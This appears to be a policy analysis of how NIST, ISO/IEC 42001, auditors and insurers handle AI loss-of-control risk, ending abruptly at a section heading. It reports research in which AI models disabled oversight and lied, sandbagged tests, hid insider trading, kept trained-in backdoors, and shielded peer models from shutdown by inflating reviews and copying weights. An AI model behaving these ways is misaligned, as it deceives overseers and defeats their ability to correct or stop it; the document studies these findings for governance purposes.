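# How auditors, risk managers, standards bodies, consultancies and insurers classified frontier AI risk after 2023

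## What loss of control means and which professions took it up

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The worry mostly concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised it in the early decades of computing, and for a long time it remained a concern of computer scientists and philosophers. From 2023, auditors, risk managers, standards bodies, consultancies and insurers also took it up. These professions had already built tools to deal with privacy breaches, biased decisions, security flaws and failures in service in AI systems, and they now had to fit loss of control into them.

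### Definitions

Two definitions of loss of control carry particular weight because large groups of experts and officials worked them out together. One, from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), requires that at least one general-purpose AI system has come to "operate outside of anyone's control" and that regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". A panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the text.

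The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (GPAI means general-purpose AI) defines loss of control more briefly, as the risk that people become unable to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Most clients of auditors and insurers fall outside it because they use such models rather than build them.

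The two definitions have different thresholds. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares them using the case of a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The case arguably meets the European definition, because the user could not "reliably direct" the system, but it does not meet the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, because the user regained control easily.

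Stix and colleagues were working from the report's January 2025 edition, which used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". They pointed out that this left unclear whether loss of control includes cases where recovery is possible, but only at enormous cost. The 2026 edition counts such cases as loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from August 2026, keeps the older phrase and also covers people passively ceding control to AI systems. Bengio and colleagues largely set aside passive loss and concentrate on systems that actively undermine oversight.

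Definitions vary even more outside these documents. Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition in the literature. Researchers disagree on whether the AI must be more intelligent than humans or only a "sufficiently capable machine", whether what is lost is control or oversight, and whether the loss must be permanent. Usage in other industries did not help, since the phrase can mean a vehicle leaving the driver's intended path in car safety and mislaid radioactive material in the nuclear industry. A profession that took up the concern after 2023 therefore had considerable freedom to decide what it covered.

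### Misuse, malfunction and misalignment

In misuse, a person uses an AI system for a harmful end, and the system stays under that person's control. Misuse can overlap with loss of control. Bengio and colleagues note that a person could deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or from a belief that AI systems should be free of it.

Ordinary malfunction is harder to distinguish from loss of control, because Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside reliability problems such as invented facts and faulty code. Within that category, they distinguish the unwanted output that present systems sometimes produce from a loss of control, which would require a system to use much greater capabilities to get around the people overseeing it. This distinction is easy to lose in a summary. ASIS International, an association of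 security managers, summarised the report for its members by describing hallucinations, flawed code and bad medical advice, with the reputational, legal and financial damage they bring, and then adding loss of control as another risk in the same category.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers or users did not intend. It can cause a loss of control, but it can also exist without one. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned the wrong goal, but the researchers could still stop it at any time. The European Code lists misalignment among the model tendencies that may give rise to a risk, along with discriminatory bias and poor reliability, and lists loss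 of control separately as one of four specified risks. Stix and colleagues argue that a "pure malfunction" could cause a loss of control even if researchers had solved alignment, provided the system already had enough access and authority.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the severe scenarios: the system must have the capabilities to undermine control, it must have a tendency to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Only the developer can do much about a model's capabilities and tendencies, but any organisation that uses AI decides which systems it connects and what it lets them do, so deployment is where most professional guidance could apply.

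### Three degrees

Stix and colleagues responded to the confusion over definitions by sorting outcomes along two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They arrived at three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. Containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible.
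- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate their economic cost. Four of the 12 end in extinction, and the rest include engineered pandemics, failures of critical infrastructure and a large war. They took the upper limit of deviation from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation.

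The method has two weaknesses. First, Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show an event that is minor but permanent, or ruinous but brief. Second, none of their 12 scenarios, which range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, is a deviation. On their logarithmic scale, where a cost of *c* dollars scores 100 × log₁₀(*c*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), deviation ends at about 62 and the mildest scenario scores about 71. Yet the wiped database is a deviation, and auditors and insurers meet events of that kind in their ordinary work. The taxonomy gives them useful terms for distinguishing a costly incident from a catastrophe, but it is much less useful for measuring either.

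### Four unusual properties

Four properties set loss of control apart from the risks these professions usually handle. A scheme meant to cover it has to account for all four.

The system itself may resist correction. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory tests in which models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would restrict their deployment. An auditor can assume that sampling invoices does not change them, but testing a frontier model may change its behaviour, so a clean result may mean only that the model recognised the test.

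Loss of control may cause irreversible harm. Much of risk management is a cycle in which an organisation has an incident, repairs the damage and tightens its procedures for next time. This cycle cannot work if control cannot be regained. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) therefore bases its response framework on whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible". It also cautions that an unrecoverable scenario need not mean extinction, and could be a lasting marginalisation of humanity.

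People outside the company bear most of the harm from loss of control, but companies' own risk tools tend to start from the company's standpoint. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a hazard analysis that explicitly takes the standpoint of frontier developers and their executives. Its list of unacceptable losses covers intellectual property, ethical and safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and control over the company's own infrastructure or code. A pandemic or a failed power grid could enter such a list only as a loss of reputation, revenue or legal standing.

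There is also little loss history. Insurers prefer to price from past claims, and a risk register, an organisation's table of risks, usually has a column for likelihood. Bengio and colleagues describe the likelihood as uncertain and the severity as potentially extreme, with experts disagreeing about both. Even *The Loss of Control Playbook* took its costs from comparable disasters or rough calculations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports evidence of AI systems using limited control-undermining capabilities in certain scenarios, but treats this as evidence about components, not about a full loss of control. A short record of losses does not prove that the risk is low, but it makes the risk's entry easy to leave blank. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that people in AI policy often regard the subject as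 closer to science fiction.

### What changed in 2023

In March 2023, technology executives and academics called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in large AI experiments. They asked, as Picciano quoted the letter on an academic blog, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" On 30 May, a one-sentence statement put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories. Critics objected immediately, and TechTarget reported that some wanted society to deal with existing AI bias instead.

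Governments took up both concerns. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described the summit's subject as risks "such as misuse, loss of control and societal harms". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union then agreed, has a milder phrase, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and neither document gives a reason for the change. An earlier paragraph of the declaration covers fairness, bias, privacy and transparency.

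The professions had a template before the warnings came. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) in January. It had begun work in 2021 under a mandate from Congress, well before the headlines about generative AI, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) pointed out. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Under safety, NIST included the ability to shut down or modify a misbehaving system as one of several practical measures. Loss of control had no separate heading, so anyone raising it within the framework had to place it under one of the seven characteristics. NIST's later profile for generative AI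 built on the same framework.

Research gave practitioners little help in combining the two sets of concerns. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety, and classed 95.4% as disengaged from the other field. A language model scored the papers, and a paper could be classed as disengaged merely for never mentioning the other field, so the figure shows that the fields did not mention each other more than that they were hostile. This was enough to let methods for dealing with bias and methods for dealing with runaway systems develop separately.

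### The professions

Internal auditors work for an organisation, test whether its safeguards function, and report to its board. External auditors belong to independent firms and mainly give shareholders an opinion on a company's accounts. Some also sell assurance on other matters, which means they independently check whether evidence supports a claim and state their conclusion.

Enterprise risk managers keep a risk register for executives and directors, which lists each risk's owner, likelihood, impact and safeguards. Consultancies sell surveys, frameworks and advice to the managers who must fill in these registers.

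Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), publish requirements and guidance that any organisation can adopt, in some cases with a certificate to show customers. Security assurers list vulnerabilities and safeguards for the engineers who build and test systems and the buyers who have to trust them. Insurers write policies for companies that want to pass on part of their losses, and use exclusions to specify which losses they refuse to cover.

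At least some people in these professions knew the scientific definition of loss of control at first hand. Deloitte, the consultancy and audit firm, was an industry reviewer of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Clara Neppel of IEEE, the engineers' association that also writes standards, was one of the report's senior advisers.

### Two meanings of "control"

In audit and risk management, a control is a testable procedure or safeguard that reduces a risk. A large company has many controls, such as requiring a second signature on large payments or reviewing each month who can open a database. In "loss of control", the word refers instead to people's ability to steer an AI system.

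Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject rarely establish what control is before discussing how people might lose it. They collect meanings from several fields. In the military, control is a commander's authority over the activities of subordinates. In management, it is the process managers use to ensure that their staff carry out a strategy. In control engineering, it means adjusting a system's input to make its output behave as desired, an idea with roots in Wiener's work on feedback.

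Their own proposal is that control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It has four requirements:

- the ability to set goals and change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs the plan;
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and the goals of the whole.

The scheme shows how the two meanings differ. An auditor's control is usually one piece of the loop, such as an alarm or an approval step. Every piece can pass its test while the whole loop fails, for instance because the AI system acts faster than a person can approve its actions. But the definition is broad enough to include an airline chatbot that offered discounts against company policy, which makes loss of control something companies have always dealt with. It therefore puts what made the 2023 warnings alarming, above all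 the chance of no recovery, at only one end of a long scale.

Both meanings can appear in the same sentence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes loss of control as models "diverging from authorized constraints" until a human operator can no longer prevent undesired outcomes. A security team can write down constraints and check them, but it is much harder to test whether an operator could still prevent the outcome, and a reader with a checklist may well check only the constraints.

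### Translation

Sociologists use the term "translation" for one group's restating of another's concern in its own categories so that it can act on it. Michel Callon developed the idea in a 1986 study of scallop farming in the Bay of Saint-Brieuc, where three researchers wanted to try a Japanese method of cultivation. They described the interests of the fishermen, their scientific colleagues and the scallops so that all of them seemed to need the researchers' programme, which Callon called an "obligatory passage point". The alliance later broke down when scallop larvae stopped attaching to the collectors and fishermen raided the protected stock. Applied to AI, the claim is that each profession will define loss of control so that the remedy requires what it already sells or certifies. Guidance that kept the scientific definition unchanged, or that called for tools the profession did not have,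 would be evidence against this claim.

The European Code, for example, defines "insider threats" to include disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models that copy themselves out of the company. This definition keeps the idea that the model may be an adversary, and it gives security teams a concern they can act on because they already know how to restrict and monitor insiders. However, their usual last resort, removing the insider from the building, may not work with a model.

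Michael Power, a British scholar of accounting, argued more broadly in *Organized Uncertainty* (2007) that an uncertainty becomes a "risk" when organisations bring it inside a management system and give it a category, an owner and a trail of documents. In his account, the need to show auditors and regulators a defensible process then shapes how organisations manage the risk, and they tend to recast outside dangers as threats to their own reputation. This can also be checked against published guidance. If Power is right, the guidance will require proof that somebody reviewed a system more often than proof that anybody could stop it, and harm to the public will appear mainly as liability, lost revenue or bad press.

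## How NIST's list of generative AI risks came to omit misalignment

In April 2024 NIST published a draft list of twelve risks from generative AI. The definition of one risk included misalignment, which had been part of the 2023 warnings. The final list, published in July, also had twelve risks, but NIST had removed misalignment from the definitions.

### The two versions

The list appears in NIST AI 600-1, a supplement to NIST's 2023 framework. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed NIST to write the supplement. NIST calls it a "profile", meaning it applies the general framework to one technology. The final version, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), defines the twelve risks and suggests just over 200 actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses.

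The profile is voluntary but may still have legal weight. According to Sheppard Mullin's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024), a law firm's summary of the draft, proposed state legislation would give companies a defence if they followed a recognised risk framework, and NIST's is among the most often cited in the United States. A company relying on that defence would have little legal reason to look for risks that NIST left out.

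The final categories are:

- information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- confabulation, meaning confidently stated falsehoods;
- dangerous, violent or hateful content;
- data privacy;
- environmental impacts;
- harmful bias or homogenization;
- human-AI configuration;
- information integrity;
- information security;
- intellectual property;
- obscene, degrading or abusive content;
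- value chain and component integration, which concerns software and data from suppliers.

In the draft, misalignment came under human-AI configuration, a category for the ways people and AI systems interact. Holistic AI's *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles* and Sheppard Mullin's summary both reproduce the draft definition. NIST changed it as follows ("GAI" is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI):

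| Draft, April 2024 | Final, July 2024 |
|---|---|
| "algorithmic aversion" | Kept |
| "automation bias or over-reliance" | Kept, as two items |
| "misalignment or mis-specification of goals and/or desired outcomes" | Removed |
| "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems" | Removed |
| "anthropomorphization" | "inappropriately anthropomorphizing GAI systems" |
| "emotional entanglement" | Kept |
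| "abuse, misuse, and unsafe repurposing by humans" | Removed here, but present in a general passage on the sources of risk |

The final definition covers only what people do or feel, whereas the draft had also covered what the system itself might do. People may distrust a system without good reason (algorithmic aversion), defer to it too readily (automation bias), treat it as human, or become attached to it.

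The draft linked deceptive behaviour to "programming or anticipated human validation". "Anticipated human validation" probably refers to sycophancy, in which a model gives answers that users are likely to approve of. If so, NIST removed from its list a fault that models already had, as well as a worry about future models.

Misalignment was easy to overlook even in the draft, where it was one of many different topics under human-AI configuration. Stanford Law School's *Emotional Entanglement in Generative AI*, a May 2024 note written to expand on that category, deals only with emotional attachment. Its main example is Replika, a companion chatbot whose users complained when the developer removed its erotic features. The note reflects only one reader's choice of subject, but it shows how such a broad category could lead a reader to overlook misalignment.

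### What remained in the final text

NIST kept some references to the subject. In an appendix on governance, it recommends acceptable-use policies to reduce several risks, including "misalignment between systems and users". One suggested action is to verify "alignment with intended purpose" using methods that explain a system's decisions. NIST tags this action with information integrity and harmful bias. Another is to use feedback from users to detect shifts in "alignment with community and societal values".

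The profile also covers deception, mostly as false content. In its section on confabulation, NIST warns that a language model could falsely claim to be human, and it describes the extent to which such models can deceive people as an emerging area of study. The reference list includes a survey of AI deception by Park and colleagues and a 2023 report by Scheurer and colleagues, who had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulation. The model used an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. NIST therefore had access to research on strategic deception.

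In the final text, NIST also recommends protocols for deactivating a system, criteria for when to do so, and clear responsibility for doing it. Under the relevant heading, carried over from the 2023 framework, organisations should be able to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". This comes close to describing misalignment without using the word. NIST tags the protocols with information security and value chain risks, and the criteria with information security alone. The advice includes no warning that a system might act to avoid being switched off.

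### The request for a separate category

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, wanted NIST to give misalignment its own category. It submitted its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) on 1 June, after NIST requested comments on the draft in the Federal Register (2024). Amazon, the American Bankers Association and Apollo Research also submitted comments (NIST, 2024).

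MIRI gave two main reasons for putting misalignment in a separate category. The first was that misalignment needs its own measurements, precautions and remedies. Training staff to trust a chatbot less, for instance, does not correct a system that has learned the wrong goal. The second was that misalignment can arise "independently of human interactions with AI systems", so it does not belong in a category about interactions.

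MIRI also explained why the problem could grow. A capable system might adopt aims such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown without anyone intending it, because these aims help with almost any other goal. MIRI warned that such a system could sabotage security systems to reduce oversight, deceive its users, copy itself to a less secure location or secretly improve its own capabilities. Developers understand little about how their models work internally, which makes this behaviour hard to predict, and they have strong economic incentives to build systems that plan further ahead with less supervision.

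MIRI conceded that AI systems at the time lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment a serious danger, and that the risks "may seem speculative". It answered that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already monitoring for them.

MIRI proposed splitting the draft category in two. Human-AI configuration would keep algorithmic aversion, automation bias or over-reliance, "inappropriate anthropomorphism" and emotional entanglement. A new misalignment category would cover mis-specified goals, deception, manipulation and power-seeking, among other things. NIST's final definition of human-AI configuration contains exactly the items that MIRI wanted to keep there, and NIST added "inappropriately" to its phrase about anthropomorphizing. But NIST did not create the misalignment category. If NIST was following MIRI, then MIRI's proposal to make misalignment more prominent helped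 to remove it from the list. This is an inference, because NIST's final profile gives no reason for the new definition and other commenters may have suggested the same items.

The suggested actions are stronger evidence that NIST used MIRI's comment. Five of MIRI's proposals have close matches in the final profile. One of them, on reviewing safeguards when a system operates in new circumstances, is identical apart from an abbreviation. In three others, NIST's changes remove part of MIRI's concern:

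- MIRI wanted protocols that would allow people to deactivate a system "even in the face of strong incentives to the contrary". NIST adopted the protocols without this clause.
- MIRI wanted a warning when a system entered a new domain, for example because it had "gained access to new information or capabilities". NIST kept the warning but not the example.
- MIRI wanted regular tests of a system's "ability to circumvent security and safety measures". NIST recommends regular tests of "vulnerabilities to possible circumvention of safety measures".

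The change to the tests matters most. In MIRI's version, the AI system might do the circumventing. NIST's wording also covers a person who tricks the system into ignoring its safeguards, which security testers already know how to look for. They could complete NIST's test without checking what the system would do by itself.

MIRI's most demanding proposals have no counterpart in the final profile. MIRI wanted developers of a system capable of large-scale harm to make an affirmative case that it was safe before continuing to develop or deploy it. MIRI also wanted tests of whether a system could "evade or manipulate evaluations", and exercises in which testers treated the system as an adversary.

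### The evidence rule

NIST limited the final profile to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" at the time of writing. It said that "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems, for example, were "not considered", and that future updates might add more risks. This rule is a plausible explanation for the change in human-AI configuration, but NIST does not link the two.

There is a good practical case for the rule. NIST wrote the profile for organisations in every sector, and a bank or hospital can do more about a risk that it can test for. NIST also described the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, made a related argument about a later NIST draft on misuse, saying that NIST should give technical guidance where it existed and label other practices "aspirational". Without some threshold,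 a risk list could include anything a commenter could imagine, and companies might respond to untestable items with paperwork alone. MIRI's own concession about the systems of 2024 also supports the rule.

The argument against it is that evidence of irreversible harm arrives too late to be useful. Commenting on NIST's earlier proposals for its general framework, the Foundation for American Innovation cited COVID-19 to show the danger of neglecting "low-probability, high-consequence risks". It wanted NIST to make these risks central.

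The rule also fits poorly with NIST's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. A risk with enormous consequences but a very uncertain probability may fail the evidence test before anyone considers the consequences. Elsewhere in the profile, NIST advises organisations to record risks they cannot measure quantitatively and to explain why they cannot. MIRI had asked NIST to add a warning against assuming that a risk is small because it is hard to measure.

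These objections apply more to the list of risks than to the suggested actions. NIST could reasonably decline to recommend tests that did not yet exist, but it could still have listed misalignment and described the evidence as limited, much as it did for weapons.

### Why weapons stayed

The weapons entry begins "In the future". NIST reports that language models in recent studies gave people planning biological attacks "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries". It also acknowledges that existing tools lack some of the capabilities it describes. Even so, NIST widened the category between the two versions, from "CBRN Information" to "CBRN Information or Capabilities".

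NIST does not explain how the weapons entry meets its rule, and it is hard to find a reading of the rule that includes weapons but excludes deception by AI systems. The entry could be defended on the grounds that the evidence was mixed, since NIST also cited work on specialised AI tools for chemistry and biology, including a 2022 paper by Urbina and colleagues, who had used drug-discovery software to generate designs for toxic molecules. But if a risk qualifies when experiments have shown only part of the danger, deception should qualify too, because the simulated stock trader was also such an experiment. If the rule instead requires evidence that current systems substantially increase the chance of real harm, NIST's own summary of the language-model studies counts against including weapons.

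The executive order better explains why NIST kept weapons on its list. The order's definition of the powerful models that most concerned the government gave three examples of serious risk: easier access to CBRN weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. NIST's final list covers weapons and cyberattacks but not the evasion of control, an omission the order makes harder to explain. NIST quotes part of the definition in a footnote, but the quotation stops before the examples.

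The weapons entry also suited existing practice better than an entry on systems that evade control would have, because it involves an outside attacker. It describes a malicious person who obtains dangerous information, and organisations can respond by restricting access, filtering outputs and consulting national security specialists.

### The regrouping in footnote 5

In another footnote, NIST suggests how organisations might sort the twelve risks into malfunctions, misuse by humans and wider societal risks. It took this scheme partly from the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the May 2024 forerunner of the report by Bengio and colleagues. The interim report placed loss of control under malfunctions, along with faulty products and bias. NIST's malfunction group contains confabulation, dangerous or violent recommendations, data privacy, supplier components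 and bias, but not loss of control.

Once NIST had settled its categories, the omission was unavoidable, because NIST was sorting its own twelve risks and loss of control was not one of them. The omission still shows that NIST borrowed the structure of a report in which loss of control had a clear place.

The footnote also seems to be older than the final definitions. It contains the title "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations", which NIST used in the draft but later changed. It also places human-AI configuration under misuse by humans. That fits the draft definition, which mentioned abuse and misuse, much better than the final one, which covers problems such as becoming attached to a chatbot that are hardly misuse. If NIST did write the footnote with the draft in mind, it was treating the category as a matter of human misuse even before it removed misalignment from it.

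### NIST's work since July 2024

NIST's other main document on powerful models, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024), covers harm that people deliberately cause with a model, but not harm from a model that pursues the wrong goal. NIST's US AI Safety Institute released the first draft in July 2024, the month in which NIST approved the final profile.

MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) welcomed NIST's draft guidance on misuse but noted that accidents and misalignment would need guidance too. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called misalignment an "equally important and parallel" concern and encouraged NIST to write similar guidelines for it or expand the existing ones. NIST released the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025 under the same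 title.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and in June his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its 2023 framework. The plan did not name the generative AI profile, but if NIST applied the same instruction to it, the entries on information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias would be the most likely to be removed. The instruction covered only removals, so it gave NIST no reason to restore misalignment to the list.

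NIST's newer work has continued to favour security. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which links AI to the institute's cybersecurity framework. In February 2026 CAISI began an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. An unsigned web guide, *NIST AI 600-1* (2026), describes the initiative as the first sign that guidance on agents would follow. According to the guide, the generative AI profile itself was still unchanged in early 2026, and no extension to agents had been announced. Standards for agents would be a natural place to return to misalignment, because a wrong goal does more damage when a system can act on it, but they could also deal only with identity, permissions and outside attackers.

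### Whether newer evidence would meet the rule

Some of the relevant evidence predates the final profile. In early 2024, researchers trained language models to behave maliciously in secret, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. Live Science's *Poisoned AI went rogue during training and couldn't be taught to behave* reports that the techniques failed and that one of them taught a model to hide the behaviour better. Because the researchers had deliberately trained the models to be malicious, the experiment showed that misalignment could be hard to remove, but not that it would arise in ordinary training.

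Later experiments examined how misalignment arises. Researchers trained a model to behave badly at one narrow task and then asked it unrelated questions. Nature Asia reports that it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model, and that these included a suggestion that AI should enslave humans. The effect appeared in several models, including GPT-4o. The researchers had still trained the model to do something bad, though not to be hostile to people in general.

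IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment closer to normal development. The researchers trained models in four "vulnerability games", each with a flaw that the models could exploit for rewards. Training aimed at improving the models' capabilities also taught some of them exploitative or deceptive behaviour. This behaviour carried over to new tasks and became more common as the models became more capable. If this trend holds, evidence from today's systems will understate the problem in later ones, which NIST's rule excludes.

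Computer scientists at two University of California campuses found that models would act to stop people from shutting down other models, for example by inflating the other models' performance reviews or saving copies of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Fortune (2026) pointed out that when a business uses one AI agent to supervise another, the supervisor may therefore not report poor work accurately. An organisation could not address this through NIST's human-AI configuration category, because the problem arises between two AI systems.

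The best remaining argument for keeping misalignment off the list is that most of this evidence comes from artificial situations. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington policy institute CSIS, acknowledges that the most worrying behaviour appears only in "deliberately constructed stress tests", and that such results do not show that models in ordinary use have malicious aims. Events in 2026 weakened this argument somewhat. Scientific American reported that evaluations of AI agents had affected the real world, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed a model release while it strengthened its security. Those cases involved failures of security and test design as well as the models' conduct, so they do not measure how common misalignment is.

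However, NIST accepted the weapons risk on the basis of artificial, controlled studies, some of which had found little effect. By the same standard, misaligned and deceptive behaviour would now qualify, because researchers have repeatedly observed it in existing models using several methods. A complete and irreversible loss of control would not qualify, because the evidence covers only some of the steps that could lead to it. NIST could therefore add a misalignment category without abandoning its rule if it defined the category by what systems have done in tests rather than by the worst outcome that might follow.

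## How ISO standards turned a hazard into a management process

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published their main AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it governs how an organisation runs a process, not how safe its product must be. Unlike NIST, which chose twelve risks to list, ISO and the IEC did not specify hazards that every organisation must examine, so an organisation can be certified without considering loss of control.

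### From scope to certificate

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is India's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, with identical text. An organisation that wants a certificate goes through these steps:

1. Scope (clause 4.3). The organisation decides which activities and AI systems the management system will cover, and records the decision. The scope can be one part of a larger company.
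2. Policy (5.2). Senior managers adopt an AI policy that commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. The organisation also sets AI objectives (6.2).
3. Risk assessment (6.1.2). The organisation identifies risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". It assesses what each could do to the organisation, to individuals and to societies, estimates a likelihood "where applicable", and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk.
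4. Impact assessment (6.1.4). The organisation works out how the deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse of its AI systems could affect individuals and societies. It must take the results into account in the risk assessment.
5. Choice of controls (6.1.3). The organisation chooses controls to deal with its risks and compares them with 38 reference controls in Annex A, to check that it has not missed a necessary one. It can leave out reference controls and add its own.
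6. Statement of applicability (6.1.3 f). This document lists the necessary controls and justifies what the organisation included and excluded. Managers also approve the plan for treating the risks and accept whatever risk remains.
7. Internal audit (9.2). Auditors acting for the organisation check whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own requirements, and whether it works in practice.
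8. Certification. ISO does not issue certificates. An independent certification body audits the management system and issues one if it finds that the system conforms.

### What a certificate covers

The organisation defines its own risk categories. Under a note to clause 6.1.1, its role is to "first adopt a vision of risk adapted to its context". The optional Annex C suggests seven sources of risk, including complex environments, poor data, faulty hardware and the level of automation. The entry on automation comes closest to covering loss of control, but it is only one sentence about possible effects on safety, fairness or security.

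An organisation must justify leaving out a control, but not leaving out a risk. The statement of applicability must reflect "all identified risks", so a risk that nobody identified does not appear in it. A certificate therefore shows that the organisation runs a process for finding and treating risks, but not that anyone examined a particular hazard.

Of the 38 controls in Annex A, 25 require the organisation to document something, such as a policy, a plan or the results of an assessment, and none requires that a person be able to stop an AI system. Michael Power's argument about defensible paperwork would predict this pattern. The guidance in Annex B goes somewhat further, suggesting that organisations explain to users how to override a system and plan how to roll it back or turn off features after a failure. But organisations do not have to justify ignoring this guidance.

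The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes how the company StackAware treated its risks under the standard. StackAware used ChatGPT and worried about copyright claims and about its sensitive data reaching other customers through training. It transferred some of the copyright risk to OpenAI through OpenAI's indemnity terms, reduced the data risk by opting out of training, and accepted a marginal remaining risk. It applied all the Annex A controls. These concerns were sensible for a company using another company's chatbot, and the standard gave it no reason to look much further.

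### A company that leaves out loss of control

Suppose a company builds an AI agent on another developer's frontier model and sells it to clients to manage their servers. The company's AI objectives are accuracy, reliability and privacy. Its risk assessment covers data leaks, mistaken commands and outages at the model's developer, but not the possibility that the agent might get around its restrictions or interfere with attempts to switch it off. The company has done everything else correctly and applies for a certificate.

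No clause names loss of control, so the certification auditor cannot object merely because it is missing. The auditor would have to show that the company failed to meet a requirement in the standard.

Clause 6.1.4, on impact assessment, gives the auditor the best grounds for an objection because it covers consequences for societies and does not depend on the company's objectives. The company could reply that an agent resisting shutdown is neither an intended use nor a foreseeable misuse. But the clause also covers the consequences of "deployment", and the auditor could point to published experiments in which models resisted shutdown. Control A.5.5 also requires an assessment of societal impacts, but it gives the auditor weaker grounds because the company can exclude a control if it gives a reason.

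The auditor could also cite Clause 6.1.1, which requires the company to determine risks according to the system's domain, context and intended use. An agent with administrator access to other companies' servers operates in an unusually risky context, and the auditor could argue that the company did not take this into account.

Clause 6.1.2 is of limited use to the auditor because it requires the company to assess consequences for societies only for "the identified risks". The auditor could use it if the company had made human control of its agents an AI objective, because the assessment would then have missed a risk to that objective. This gives companies a bad incentive to promise less, so that their auditors have less to object to.

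An auditor could therefore object, but the objection would rest on a judgement about what was foreseeable, and many auditors would probably record it as a suggestion. Even a successful objection might change little, because the standard sets no upper limit on acceptable risk. The company could add loss of control to its risk assessment, rate it as very unlikely and have a manager accept the risk.

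The auditor would have a stronger case after an incident. If the agent wiped a client's database and the company treated this as a failure to meet its requirements, clause 10.2 would require it to consider what caused it and whether something similar could happen elsewhere. This would help only if the company could recover from the first incident.

### Risk guidance and controllability

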